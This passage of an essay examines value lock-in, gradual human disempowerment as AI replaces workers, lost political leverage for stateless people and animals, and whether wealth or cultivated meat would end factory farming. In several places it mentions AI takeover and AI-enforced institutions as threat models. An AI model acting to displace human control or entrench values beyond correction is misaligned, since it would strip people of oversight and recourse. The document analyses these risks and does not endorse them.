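Language models may already be narrowing the range of people's ideas, though this is much milder than fixing values so that nobody can change them. According to *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), language models learn people's beliefs from text, repeat them to users, and then learn from what the users write next. The paper reports sudden and lasting drops in the diversity of ideas after new versions of GPT came out. The timing fits the hypothesis, but new versions may also attract different users or tasks, which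 could explain the drops.

Competition between states is another source of change that could disappear. Brazil closed its slave trade after years of pressure from the Royal Navy, and refugees can sometimes flee to a country that treats them better. Under a single world power, a persecuted minority would have nowhere to go and no foreign government to appeal to. A humane world power could end a cruel practice everywhere at once, but MacAskill thinks the people most likely to win that much power are more sadistic, narcissistic and manipulative than average. He also thinks a dictator would never have to listen to an opposing view. People could also lose control without a dictator, through gradual disempowerment, as AI takes over their roles one by one.

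Finally, many powers could each keep what they have for ever if attacking were much harder than defending. Defenders have never kept that advantage on Earth, because attackers eventually found ways to overcome castles and trenches. In space, the distances might make it last. If nobody can conquer a settled star system, whoever claims it first can keep it indefinitely. Those claims could come early. MacAskill estimates that sending small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond would probably take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output.

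### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government that can secure its power for ten years, uses that time to find a way to stay in power for another twenty, and then uses those twenty to secure forty more. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the speed a rocket needs to escape a planet's gravity.

A regime's chance of lasting depends heavily on whether the danger to it keeps shrinking. Suppose, in a made-up example that is not MacAskill's, that a regime has a 10% chance of falling in the first of 20 equal periods. Its chance of surviving all 20 is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If the danger stays the same, that is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the danger halves each period, it is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 81%.

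| Chance of falling in each period | Survives 5 periods | Survives 20 periods | Survives 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| Starts at 10%, shrinks by a tenth each time | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| Starts at 10%, halves each time | 82% | 81% | 81% |

In the bottom row, the regime's chance of never falling is also about 81%. Nearly all of its risk of falling comes in the first five periods. People neglected by such a regime would have their best chance of changing it early, when it may still look temporary.

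The middle row still gives a 36% chance of lasting forever, so the danger doesn't have to shrink quickly, but it must shrink towards zero fast enough for the future risks to add up to a finite total. There might be some danger that no regime can reduce, such as a split within the ruling group. Finnveden and colleagues are most unsure about cybersecurity, because a single hack could do worldwide damage when one institution runs everything. But a small constant risk could take a very long time to matter. A regime with a 1% chance of falling every million years would have a 99% chance of outlasting the first million.

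Rulers would have ordinary reasons to take steps toward fixing values in place. New technology might let small groups make biological weapons, and widespread surveillance would protect the public as well as the government. AI could also speed up social change so much that a leader would face as much upheaval as several revolutions in one lifetime. People with good values would also have reason to seek stability, since a liberal government that leaves the future open may be leaving it open to fascists. Finnveden and colleagues think some stability may be necessary just to stop somebody worse from locking in their own values.

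### What could be fixed for the neglected

Some legislators are already trying to settle who can count as a legal person. In 2022 Idaho became the first US state to rule out personhood for animals, AI and the natural environment. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned the state House about orangutans with rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise legal personhood in AI systems, bodies of water, plants, animals or any other nonhuman living thing. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine state legislatures that have introduced or enacted such laws about AI. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2.

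These statutes do limited harm to animals as ordinary law, because the next legislature can repeal them and a state can punish cruelty to a dog without making the dog a person. The same words would be much more dangerous in an AI-enforced constitution. Judges have sometimes helped an excluded group by reading existing law in a new way, as English judges did for James Somerset, but a restored copy of the original AI interpreter could reject such readings.

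MacAskill suggests that the American founders might pass on some of their values for an extremely long time, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds liberal ideas into AI-enforced institutions. But the founders' constitution also obliged free states to return people who had escaped from slavery. An AI that faithfully enforced it would have had to allow amendments, but these need the consent of three quarters of the states. In 1860, 15 of the 33 states permitted slavery, enough to block an amendment abolishing it. That amendment passed only after a civil war, which a strong enough enforcer would have prevented.

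A text that protected only citizens would do similar harm to stateless people. Its drafters might not notice, because almost everyone they know is a citizen of somewhere, but a stateless person at the meeting could quickly point out the problem. A text that left out chickens is more likely to go uncorrected, even if its drafters consult widely, because chickens can't point out the mistake.

Rules that preserve nature as it is could harm wild animals. Suppose a treaty required all future governments to keep forests and seas as they were in 2030. Its drafters would probably be thinking of beauty and species, not the individual fish and birds, most of which die of hunger, disease or predation soon after hatching. If people later learned how to spare some of these animals, the treaty would make that harder. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* lists the lock-in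 or expansion of natural ecosystems among the possible effects of AI on animals. Expansion could mean taking those ecosystems to other planets.

Good intentions do little to prevent this kind of mistake. Ben West, who has written on AI and animal advocacy, cites the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth, which gives every being a right against genetic changes that threaten its integrity or healthy functioning. West fears that locking in this right would stop people from altering farmed animals so that they feel less pain. Others would object to such changes, and people also disagree about whether most wild animals' lives are bad on balance. A people who regard their valley as an ancestor may want it left exactly as it is. A permanent rule for that valley alone would respect their view without deciding whether people may alter nature elsewhere, including on other planets.

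Poor countries could lose out when others divide up resources in space. If whoever arrived first could keep a star system, a few rich countries and companies would take nearly all of them. In an auction, the tenth of humanity in extreme poverty could bid almost nothing, whereas an equal division among people would give them a tenth of the star systems. If owners could easily defend their shares, no later government could redistribute those shares by force, and the descendants of the poor would depend on gifts. They might live comfortably but have no say in how others use nearly all resources.

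Economic systems could also lock in harm to animals. Singleton (2025), in *Preventing Animal Suffering Lock-in*, observes that AI, climate breakdown and inequality are destabilising an economic system that treats some 1.6 trillion animals a year as commodities. The system that replaces it could have new defaults that are just as harmful. Singleton also sees the disruption as a rare chance to set better ones, and wants advocates to start preparing now.

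### Whether action now can make a difference

Lizka Vaintrob and West are much more doubtful about present action. In a short review for the animal charity Anima International, they advise advocates to treat the effects of most current work as worth about zero once AI has transformed society. Their example is a promise by McDonald's to use cage-free eggs. Campaigners can hold the company to it today because customers and managers care about its reputation. After a transformation, the company might not exist, or eggs might no longer come from hens. Even if the company and hens' eggs were both still around, new managers could say that everything had changed. According to West, companies have already treated a 40% rise in egg prices as a good enough excuse to abandon such pledges.

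Allowing for AI makes a large difference to a campaign's estimated impact. One estimate of the Polish branch's work assumed company commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. With a rough allowance for AI, Vaintrob and West get nine years. As a simple rule, they suggest ignoring any benefit that takes more than ten years to arrive.

Vaintrob and West disagree with advocates who reply that even a tiny chance of helping animals after the transition is worth a lot because there could be so many of them. They argue that in a world nobody can picture, an intervention may be as likely to do harm as good, in which case a larger number of animals increases the expected harm and the expected good equally. They want a concrete reason to expect an effect to last and to be good.

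This is a sensible demand, but "about zero" is too low for anyone who thinks a slow transition is a real possibility. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that AI will change agriculture gradually should still count about a fifth of a pledge's later value. Most of today's customers will also still be alive in ten years, with much the same tastes. Vaintrob and West spent two or three days on the subject, which few people have studied, and they call their conclusions tentative.

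Vaintrob and West make an exception for identifiable lock-ins. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, has instructions to buy surplus farm products, which helps keep farms in business when demand falls. If a future AI enforced a law like that to the letter, it might keep animal farms running after everyone had stopped eating meat. A treaty clause that guaranteed the continuation of historical practices could do the same. In such cases, advocates would have the concrete reason they usually lack, because they could name the rule and explain what would keep it in force. Vaintrob and West found no specific project ready for funding, so for now the exception mainly justifies watching for such rules. The exception would also apply to a clause that reserved rights for citizens.

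Michael Dickens, who also writes about AI and animal welfare, thinks advocates still underestimate how strange the future will be. He sees only two plausible outcomes: either AI progress slows down, or superintelligence brings changes on the scale of digital minds and self-replicating space probes. He thinks it is implausible that AI would transform society while factory farms survive. Many advocates expect AGI to make cultivated meat cheap but farm lobbies to keep it illegal. Dickens replies that they expect AGI to speed up research but overlook that it would also do the work of lobbyists, voters' advisers and lawmakers. He also argues that nobody can plan a campaign for that world, because people can't predict what a superhuman strategist will do, any more than they can predict Magnus Carlsen's chess moves well enough to beat him.

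Dickens's argument works well against plans that change one part of society and leave the rest alone, but it is weaker against lock-in. He says there is no obvious mechanism that would give today's politics any force after AGI. An AI-enforced constitution would be such a mechanism if the people who control the first AGI chose to write today's rules into it. A civilisation that builds space probes could still decide that only humans count, and settle the galaxy on that basis. Dickens supports continued attention to lock-ins and leans, without much confidence, towards the view that advocating a pause in AI development is the best thing animal advocates can do.

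A more general objection is that the effects of anything we do now will eventually "wash out" as later events overwhelm them. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel applies this objection to the next billion years and beyond. Suppose each century brings a 50% chance that something breaks the chain between an action today and its intended result. A billion years contains ten million centuries, so the chance that the chain survives them all is less than one in a number with a million zeros. Schwitzgebel also considers a far more optimistic case, in which good values have become secure and the chance of losing them is only 1% every million years. Their chance of lasting a billion years would still be only 0.004%.

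Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone can tell which present actions would help. To show how easy it is to invent reasons for an action, he constructs an argument for nuclear war that he does not endorse. He imagines that a war now would have a 5% chance of ending humanity but would make the survivors slightly more careful, cutting the risk of extinction from 2% to 1.9% per century. Humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would then rise from 13.3% to 14.0%. He argues that similar stories with similarly invented numbers support the plans that people do recommend.

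MacAskill replies that the past is a poor guide to how much the future will keep changing, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins and then settles in one slot. History has been turbulent because rulers died, heirs disagreed, inventions upset the balance of power and neighbours invaded, and advanced AI could end all of these. Schwitzgebel's calculations assume a risk that never falls, as in the top row of the table above, whereas lock-in escape velocity is the claim that it can fall. Schwitzgebel does consider AI-enforced lock-in, but doubts that we could bind creative and intelligent descendants for ever. That reply is strong only if the descendants are free to think for themselves, rather than designed to agree.

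MacAskill adds that many people who raise the wash-out objection are inconsistent, because they make an exception for preventing an AI takeover. An AI that took over would probably build a civilisation of its own, so they must believe they can predict which of two civilisations would be better. He sees no strong reason why they could judge that but have no view on whether American or Chinese dominance would be better.

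He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, so on his estimate, events before 2100 will settle about a third of the current uncertainty about how good the future will be. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The figure is a personal judgement, not a calculation, and it does not show whether people who care about neglected people and animals can steer those events.

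The case for protecting neglected groups doesn't depend on effects a billion years from now. If farms kept killing land animals at the 2024 rate for another century, they would kill nearly nine trillion. A child born stateless this year needs a nationality within her lifetime. Schwitzgebel accepts that people can make humble guesses about the next thousand years, and even Vaintrob and West's ten years leave time to object to a bad clause in a treaty.

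It is also easier to see that a permanent exclusion would be a mistake than to know the ideal permanent rule. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as voting and moral reflection. Such an institution could keep out a tyrant and still let later generations discover that chickens or stateless people had been owed more. Advocates can ask for this kind of institution without knowing what the future will look like. But a vote protects the neglected only if some voters care about them and the people or machines in charge still have to obey the result.

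## What leverage people keep when AI does the work

A government respects election results partly because it needs the voters, who pay most of its taxes, staff its offices and fill its army. A president who annulled a result would risk strikes, lost revenue and soldiers who disobey. If AI did all this work, people could keep the legal right to vote but lose much of their power to make rulers respect the results. Neglected people would lose what little leverage they have, and the allies of neglected people and animals would be weaker too.

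### Losing influence without a coup

In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without anyone seizing power. They argue that these systems serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people to do the work and the thinking, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

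A factory that needs machinists has to pay them, and they can stop production by refusing to work. If AI does the job, the money for their wages goes to the owners, and the machinists also lose influence as customers because they have less to spend. Firms may have little choice about switching to AI. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* predicts that early adopters will prosper and their rivals will copy them. If a board later tried to overrule its AI's strategy, the share price might collapse because the AI's plan really was more profitable.

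Ideas that leave their followers unable to work or fight have tended to die out, but that check on culture would disappear if human work no longer mattered. AI also makes persuasion easier. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a ruling group that needs majority support but can't be sure which policies it will want later. Such a group benefits from an evenly split public, because it can then win a majority for either side by persuading only a few people. If two elites compete, each may instead prefer a united public that its rival can't easily win over. In either case, rulers who can easily change what voters want have less reason to give them what they want now.

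The state could fund itself by taxing AI companies and use AI officials and robot police. It would then gain little from good schools or a loyal population.

A loss in one system can cause losses in the others. Suppose self-driving lorries replace a country's drivers. Their union can no longer stop deliveries, and it loses the dues that funded a political party. The haulage companies, now richer, fund the other party and AI-made campaigns promoting cheap freight. The next government cuts retraining, so fewer drivers find other work, and the union shrinks again.

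*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, accepts that most people could lose power in this way but doubts that everyone would. All income would go to the human owners of capital unless AI systems earned wages, which governments could tax. People with money would still decide which films and ideas sell. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control and, if so, agree to prevent it. Its guess is that if AI does what its developers want, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

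This seems right about the people at the top, but it gives neglected groups little reassurance. A stateless family has no more leverage over a handful of owners and officials than over an economy that nobody controls. The main difference is that human rulers may have some sympathy for other humans, and could also lock in whatever values they have.

Jedlička (*Why do we need social singularity?*, 2026) objects that these scenarios show society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition. They include feedback that worsens the danger but none that slows it. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so the prospect of mass automation could cause strikes, new parties and perhaps violent conflict long before it happens. That would also be the best time to resist, because workers can only strike while employers need them. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect workers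 to resist, but not to expect them to win or to share the gains with outsiders.

### Why elites gave people the vote

When Earl Grey, the British prime minister, introduced his reform bill in 1831, he told Parliament that he opposed universal suffrage and aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The resulting Reform Act raised the electorate to only 813,000 and left more than 23 million people without a vote. But the Act also weakened the slaveholders in the House of Commons, so unrest in Britain indirectly helped enslaved people in the colonies.

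Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites who feared revolution gave the poor the vote, and with it a lasting power to tax the rich, because the poor would not have trusted them to keep handing out money. The poor can threaten revolution only at certain times, such as during a slump or after a lost war, so an elite could break its promise once the danger had passed. The vote gives the poor a way to enforce the promise after that.

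In their model, each period brings a serious threat of revolution with probability *q*. If *q* is high, say nine years in ten, the elite will have to pay nearly every year, so the poor can count on handouts and accept them instead of the vote. If *q* is one in ten, this year's handout may be the last for a decade, so the poor would rather revolt, and the elite has to extend the vote to stop them. The threshold between these outcomes is higher in more unequal societies, where the poor have more to gain from revolution. The model therefore surprisingly predicts that a well-organised working class may get welfare first and real democracy later. Germany fits this prediction. It had the largest socialist party in Europe, and its chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, introduced social insurance in the 1880s. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) notes that he did so while banning the party whose supporters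 he was trying to win over.

*Crisis without Collapse* cites a study by Aidt and Jensen which found that, between 1820 and 1938, European countries tended to extend the vote when there were signs of a revolutionary threat. After revolutions broke out in France and Germany in 1848, Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all made democratic reforms, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition between parties and pressure from the middle class also contributed, especially to votes for women. Fear of revolution is probably only part of the explanation, but its disappearance could still matter.

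A simpler rule than theirs shows how automation could change an elite's decision about whether to concede. Unlike their model, it does not assume that any revolt succeeds. Let *p* be the probability that resistance is effective, *L* the share of output that the elite loses if it is, and *C* the cost of conceding. A purely selfish elite concedes when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | Expected loss | *C* | Decision |
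|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do the work | 1/2 | 30% | 15% | 10% | Concede |
| AI does the work | 1/2 | 1% | 0.5% | 10% | Refuse |
| AI does the work, cheap demand | 1/2 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% | Concede |
| AI also does the policing, cheap demand | 1/10 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | Refuse |

The third row offers some hope, because economic growth can make an expensive demand cheap. If output grew fiftyfold, a health service that used to cost 10% of it would cost 0.2%. Real elites also have some conscience, and might pay that much without any threat. But growth doesn't reduce the share of output that elites could lose by sharing power, because voters could still demand a large part of it.

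In terms of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, automation would push *q* towards zero and keep it there, so people who give up their leverage in exchange for a promised income would have no way to enforce the promise. They would do better to demand lasting institutions while they still have leverage. Even that may not be enough, because the model assumes that an elite can never take the vote back. In France, the revolution of 1848 brought votes for all men, but two years later new restrictions took the vote away from 2.8 million of them. Modern democracies are much better established, but they have never had to survive under governments that didn't need their voters.

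### What oil-rich states suggest

Some governments already get most of their revenue from oil rather than from their people's work, and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses them as a model for life after AGI. A government that taxes engineers and shopkeepers has a reason to build schools, roads and fair courts, because these raise its revenue. An oil state has less reason to do so, because it needs only enough workers to produce and export the oil. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken this incentive further, because AI won't run out and could also replace the soldiers and officials whom oil states still need.

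However, oil-rich states vary enormously in how much their people benefit. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Eibl and Hertog. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each was ruled by one autocrat for decades. Both later earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

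*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2024) attributes such differences to threats against the regime. Oman's rulers faced a left-wing insurgency in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over, and statistical tests across many countries support this explanation. The findings suggest that people who aren't economically useful can still get something from their rulers as long as they pose a threat. They would keep this leverage only if they could still threaten a state with robot police.

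Norway is the usual counterexample. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the best off in the world. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and Drago and Laine cite research suggesting that other well-established democracies also avoided political harm from oil discoveries. But the Norwegian government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil and still depends on people who work and pay taxes, so we can't infer from Norway what would happen in a democracy that no longer depended on them.

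Scholars also disagree about how general the resource curse is. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, finds robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, think the political curse is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. The United States and Canada stayed democratic while resources helped make them rich, and Mexico and Indonesia became democracies despite their oil. Oil money arguably helped pay for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and in some places oil may even have helped new democracies survive. The comparison with oil is therefore weak evidence that AI would destroy an established democracy, but it is more worrying for people who already live under a dictator.

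Even generous oil states can leave out the people with the least power. Kuwait gives its citizens free health care and secure government jobs. Around 100,000 stateless people there, known as the Bidoon, do not get these benefits on the same terms, even though many of their families have lived in Kuwait for generations.

### Who loses leverage first

People with shares, land or savings could still have an income if wages disappeared, but *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* notes that only a small fraction of people own enough capital for this. Almost everyone in extreme poverty has only their work to withhold, though that can give them a lot of leverage. In 2013, after the collapse of the Rana Plaza factory killed more than 1,100 people and garment workers went on strike, Bangladesh raised their minimum wage by about 77%. The workers had leverage because the factories needed them and foreign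 brands needed the factories. If robots sewed shirts cheaply in the countries that buy them, a similar strike would achieve little.

Many of the very poorest people grow their own food and have never had this kind of leverage, but they would lose the chance of gaining it. Factory work helped turn farm labourers in Britain, South Korea and China into people whom employers and governments had to take seriously. Automation could eliminate factory jobs before most of Africa has had the same opportunity.

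Displaced workers who can vote may demand a share of AI's profits. Stateless people and many prisoners can't vote, and most national elections exclude migrant workers. Employers who need migrants sometimes lobby to let them stay, but would have no reason to once machines could do the same work.

Some governments also have much less revenue to share. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes a divide between a "Compute North", the few countries that hold the chips for running advanced AI, and a "Compute South" that has to rent them. If a bank in Malawi replaces its clerks with a system hosted in the United States, Malawi loses their income tax while the fees go abroad. Even a democratic government that wanted to support the clerks might not be able to afford it, and the clerks have no vote in the country where the profits end up.

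### Animals, who never had leverage

Broiler chickens have no leverage to lose to automation, but the people who advocate for them could lose the votes and buying power they use on the chickens' behalf. Advocates would also lose a source of evidence if farms were fully automated, because much of the footage that turned the public against cages came from investigators who took jobs on farms.

Ordinary people also buy the meat that chickens are raised for, so weakening them wouldn't necessarily be bad for chickens. If wages collapsed and no other income replaced them, billions of people could afford less meat, and a few thousand very rich owners couldn't eat 88 billion animals a year. That would be a terrible way to help animals, but it shows that human influence and animal welfare can move in opposite directions.

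Animals might be better off if AI systems made most decisions and cared about them more than people do. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues more generally that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be a good outcome, because humans are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. People have had almost complete power over farmed animals throughout the rise of factory farming, and AI systems would not need extraordinary compassion to treat these animals better.

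"Aligned" usually means doing what developers or users want, and most of them eat meat. An AI system that served them perfectly would run livestock sheds more efficiently. Animals would benefit only from a system that gave their interests independent weight, and whether anyone should build such a system is a separate question. An AI that cared about neither people nor animals could be worse for both, for instance by covering the land with data centres and solar panels. So animal advocates have little reason to welcome the loss of human influence unless they know what will replace it. With human allies, they can at least see what works. Losing human influence looks even riskier for stateless people, because they could use political power themselves if they had it.

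### What might survive automation

The simplest reply to the argument is that people would still have their legal rights. Voters could regulate AI and redistribute what it produces, owners could collect dividends, and courts could enforce contracts. The law could also ensure that people still own the property AI systems manage. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of company that AI systems would run but identifiable people would have to own. These protections don't depend on having a job. Pensioners, for example, are among the most politically influential groups even though they do no paid work.

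But pensioners live among people who work and expect to retire themselves. Courts need officials and police to carry out their rulings, and if machines do this work, enforcement depends on whom the machines obey. Property rights depend on the same enforcement, and savers would also have to guess which assets would keep their value while the economy changed completely. Legal rights will probably last for a while out of habit and because violating them looks bad, but they protect a voter with a pension fund much better than someone with neither a vote nor savings.

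*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that society can deal with these problems as they appear, since they would develop slowly and AI could help solve them. This is reasonable for people who will notice the problem while they still have power. But the first people to feel it would be those who already have the least influence, and others might take their complaints as a sign of ordinary poverty.

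Cheap AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, could help such people directly. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that publicly provided agents could fill in forms and apply for benefits that people don't know they can claim. A stateless man might have a right to a nationality through a grandparent but not know about the law that grants it, and be unable to afford a lawyer to find it. An agent that speaks his language could find the law, draft the application and follow up with the ministry.

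Sharp and colleagues also explain why agents might widen the gap. Access can differ in whether people have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. When a tenant's one free agent negotiates against a landlord's hundred expensive ones, the tenant may do worse than if both sides used people. Agents should therefore help poor claimants most where the law already entitles them to something and nobody is paying to oppose them. They can't give people rights that the law denies. Many stateless people would also struggle to get an agent, since companies may ask for identity papers and bank accounts that they lack.

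Governments could also set taxes early, while voters still have leverage. They need a replacement for taxes on work. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly the amount of taxable work responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 and capital's share rises from 40% to 90%, the maximum falls from about 46% of GDP to under 10%.

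Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write and that AI companies bill for. At a 10% rate, a company would owe 10 cents for every $1 of tokens it sold. The tax would apply only to final customers' use, so that businesses along a supply chain weren't taxed repeatedly. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens from outside, use typical usage if that failed, and inspect the system itself as a last resort. The money would go to the country where the customer uses the AI, so Malawi could collect tax when people there used a chatbot that ran on chips in the United States. But Malawi would get nothing from the system that replaced the bank's clerks, because the bank is a business customer.

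Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that firms could avoid the tax by running models on their own machines, and that the leading AI powers might block it. They are also too pessimistic about oil states. Their claim that most Omanis live in abject poverty is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child deaths. But the comparison with oil raises a problem for their plan, because a token tax would also give governments money that doesn't depend on their people's work. Governments could spend it on clinics or give it to the president's friends. A legal right to a share would make the tax much more useful to neglected people, but it would have to cover all residents, not only citizens, to reach stateless people.

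*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares policies across three stages. In the first, people use AI as a tool. In the second, AI fully automates some essential tasks, and in the third it automates them all. Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests settling the policies for the third stage during the first two, while those in power still have much to lose by refusing workers' demands.

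### How far displacement has gone

AI had not caused mass unemployment by late 2026. In August, Sharp and colleagues described the evidence as mixed. Studies of the whole economy suggest relative stability, but studies of the industries most exposed to AI find that firms are hiring fewer junior workers, while employment of senior workers has held steady or grown. In some firms, AI tools have helped the least experienced staff most. However, most of these studies describe AI that assists a worker, and predate agents that can do much of a job alone.

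The best-known warning sign comes from American payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work. Irwin and colleagues report this as a 16% rise in unemployment, which is different because someone who fails to get a programming job may find another job or stay at university. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring by technology companies may also explain some of the fall.

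These figures suggest that most workers still have most of their leverage, but that it could shrink quietly. A company may face a strike if it dismisses a thousand people, but not if it stops recruiting, because people it never hired can't strike.

The first people affected in rich countries are mostly educated and able to vote, so they are well placed to demand help, but it is less clear that they would demand it for anyone else. Research on industrial robots, an earlier kind of automation, is discouraging. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found that American districts with more exposure to robots swung further towards Donald Trump in 2016. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), who studied 13 western European countries, found that people whose jobs were more vulnerable to robots were more likely to support the radical right. Voters may respond differently to language models. But the workers in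 these studies had political influence, and many used it to support politicians who promised to do less for foreigners.

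## Whether wealth and technology would end the neglect by themselves

Neglected groups would need less leverage if helping them were free. Factory farms exist because people want cheap meat, and extreme poverty lasts partly because ending it would cost other people money. If AI produced a substitute cheaper than chicken and made the world a thousand times richer, factory farming and extreme poverty might end even if people cared no more about chickens or poor people than they do today. Some people who work on risks from AI think this is so likely that they leave farmed animals off their list of long-term problems.

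### Would cheap substitutes end factory farming?

Companies grow cultivated meat from animal cells in steel tanks, so nobody has to raise or kill a whole animal. *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, a post on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, guesses that there is an 80% chance of someone developing it successfully and a 70% chance that it would then displace factory farming. Together these give a 56% chance, which the post raises to about 60% to allow for other ways factory farming might end. It goes no higher than 70% for displacement because only about 13% of people surveyed in the US and UK said they would prefer cultivated meat to ordinary meat. The post grants that such surveys are imperfect, since few people saw much use for computers before they had one.

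A critic accepts the 80% but lowers the 70% to 40%, which brings the product to 32%. The critic argues that the advances that would make cultivated meat cheap would make ordinary meat cheap too. Robots that can run a cell factory can also run a barn, and a better understanding of cells helps breeders as well. Eventually, both products would cost little more than the corn and soy that go into them. Cultivated meat should need less feedstock, because animals use energy on bones and thinking, but the saving is small for efficient animals. Farmed shrimp, for example, need less than two kilos of feed per kilo of growth. The critic imagines a millionaire who can buy a year's supply of ordinary meat for $10 or cultivated meat for $10.25. The price difference wouldn't matter to the millionaire, who would choose based on taste and tradition, which currently favour meat from animals.

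This objection is strong because new products often win by being cheaper, and very rich shoppers would hardly notice the lower price. It is weaker for the years before everyone is rich. If many people lose their wages during the transition to transformative AI, a substitute at half the price of chicken could sell very well, and habits formed then might last. Both the 70% and the 40% are guesses about shoppers who have never seen the product in a store.

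The critic also assumes that humans will go on living much as they do now. Matt Reardon, who expects factory farming to disappear, thinks this is the mistake. He thinks a civilisation that can settle space will have far better uses for matter and energy than raising livestock, and that only a pathological attachment to tradition would keep the farms going. Another participant gives the example of a company that wants to mine Venus. It could make the whole planet habitable for human miners or send robots, which don't eat meat.

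The critic answers that what counts as efficient depends on what people want. Eating soybeans directly is already more efficient than feeding them to animals, yet most people still prefer to eat the animals. Reardon is probably right about Venus, but his argument is weaker for Earth, where some people may choose to stay biological even if most minds become digital, much as the Amish live without many modern machines. Those people could keep hens in cages for centuries, even if everyone else lost interest in food.

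People might also take factory farming into space. *Factory farming in a cosmic future* gives a 75% chance that factory farms there will eventually be technically and commercially feasible if humans settle in space. It cites an estimate by Yip Fai Tse that people spread throughout the Solar System could farm as many as a thousand trillion trillion vertebrates. But even if such farms are feasible, they might not be built, because a colony that has to make its own air and soil would have good reason to grow food that wastes fewer resources.

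### Whether producers would switch first

Meat companies could switch to cultivated meat even if shoppers never asked for it. Growing meat from cells avoids bird flu and needs no slaughterhouse. One reader of an essay on cultivated meat, drawing on Bruce Friedrich's book *Meat*, argues that the largest companies might welcome the change because they have relatively little money tied up in farms, could use patents to keep out competitors, and could adjust production to demand more quickly. But AI could also detect disease early in ordinary barns, which would reduce cultivated meat's advantage.

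Wealth could help the animals that remain on farms. Space, straw and sturdier breeds cost money, but people spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer, so the extra cost would be trivial in a very rich society. The critic who gives farming a good chance of surviving is more hopeful about improving conditions on farms, because that doesn't require anyone's values to change. Many people already say they care about how farms treat animals, and they might pay for better treatment if they hardly noticed the price.

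Lewis Bollard, who directed farm animal welfare work at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, gave an example of such a cheap improvement in a 2025 interview with Patel, *Artificial meat is harder than artificial intelligence*. The egg industry has no use for male chicks and kills about eight billion of them a year on the day they hatch. Scanners can now identify male eggs early in incubation, so hatcheries can discard them. Bollard estimates that about $10 million of public and charitable money got the technology started. By the time of the interview, a third of the European egg industry was using it, and it had spared about 200 million chicks. This is good evidence that technology can end a cruel practice, but the industry did not adopt it unprompted, since campaigners had drawn attention to the killing and governments and donors had paid for the early work.

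Bollard told Patel that the end of factory farming is "far from inevitable". The number of animals on factory farms grows by about 2% a year, which would double it in 35 years. Chicken is especially hard to beat on price because a bird turns roughly two kilos of cheap grain into one kilo of meat, and farmers have already cut almost every other cost, including spending on the animals' comfort. Bollard expected AGI to improve the alternatives, but he did not think the most likely outcome was cultivated meat that costs less than factory-farmed chicken. Even if cultivated meat became that cheap, many people would want what they think of as real meat, and some governments would ban the substitute. In *Not inevitable, not impossible*, he complains that people who think factory farming is bound to end and people who think it never will both conclude there is no point in fighting it.

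### Cultivated meat in 2026

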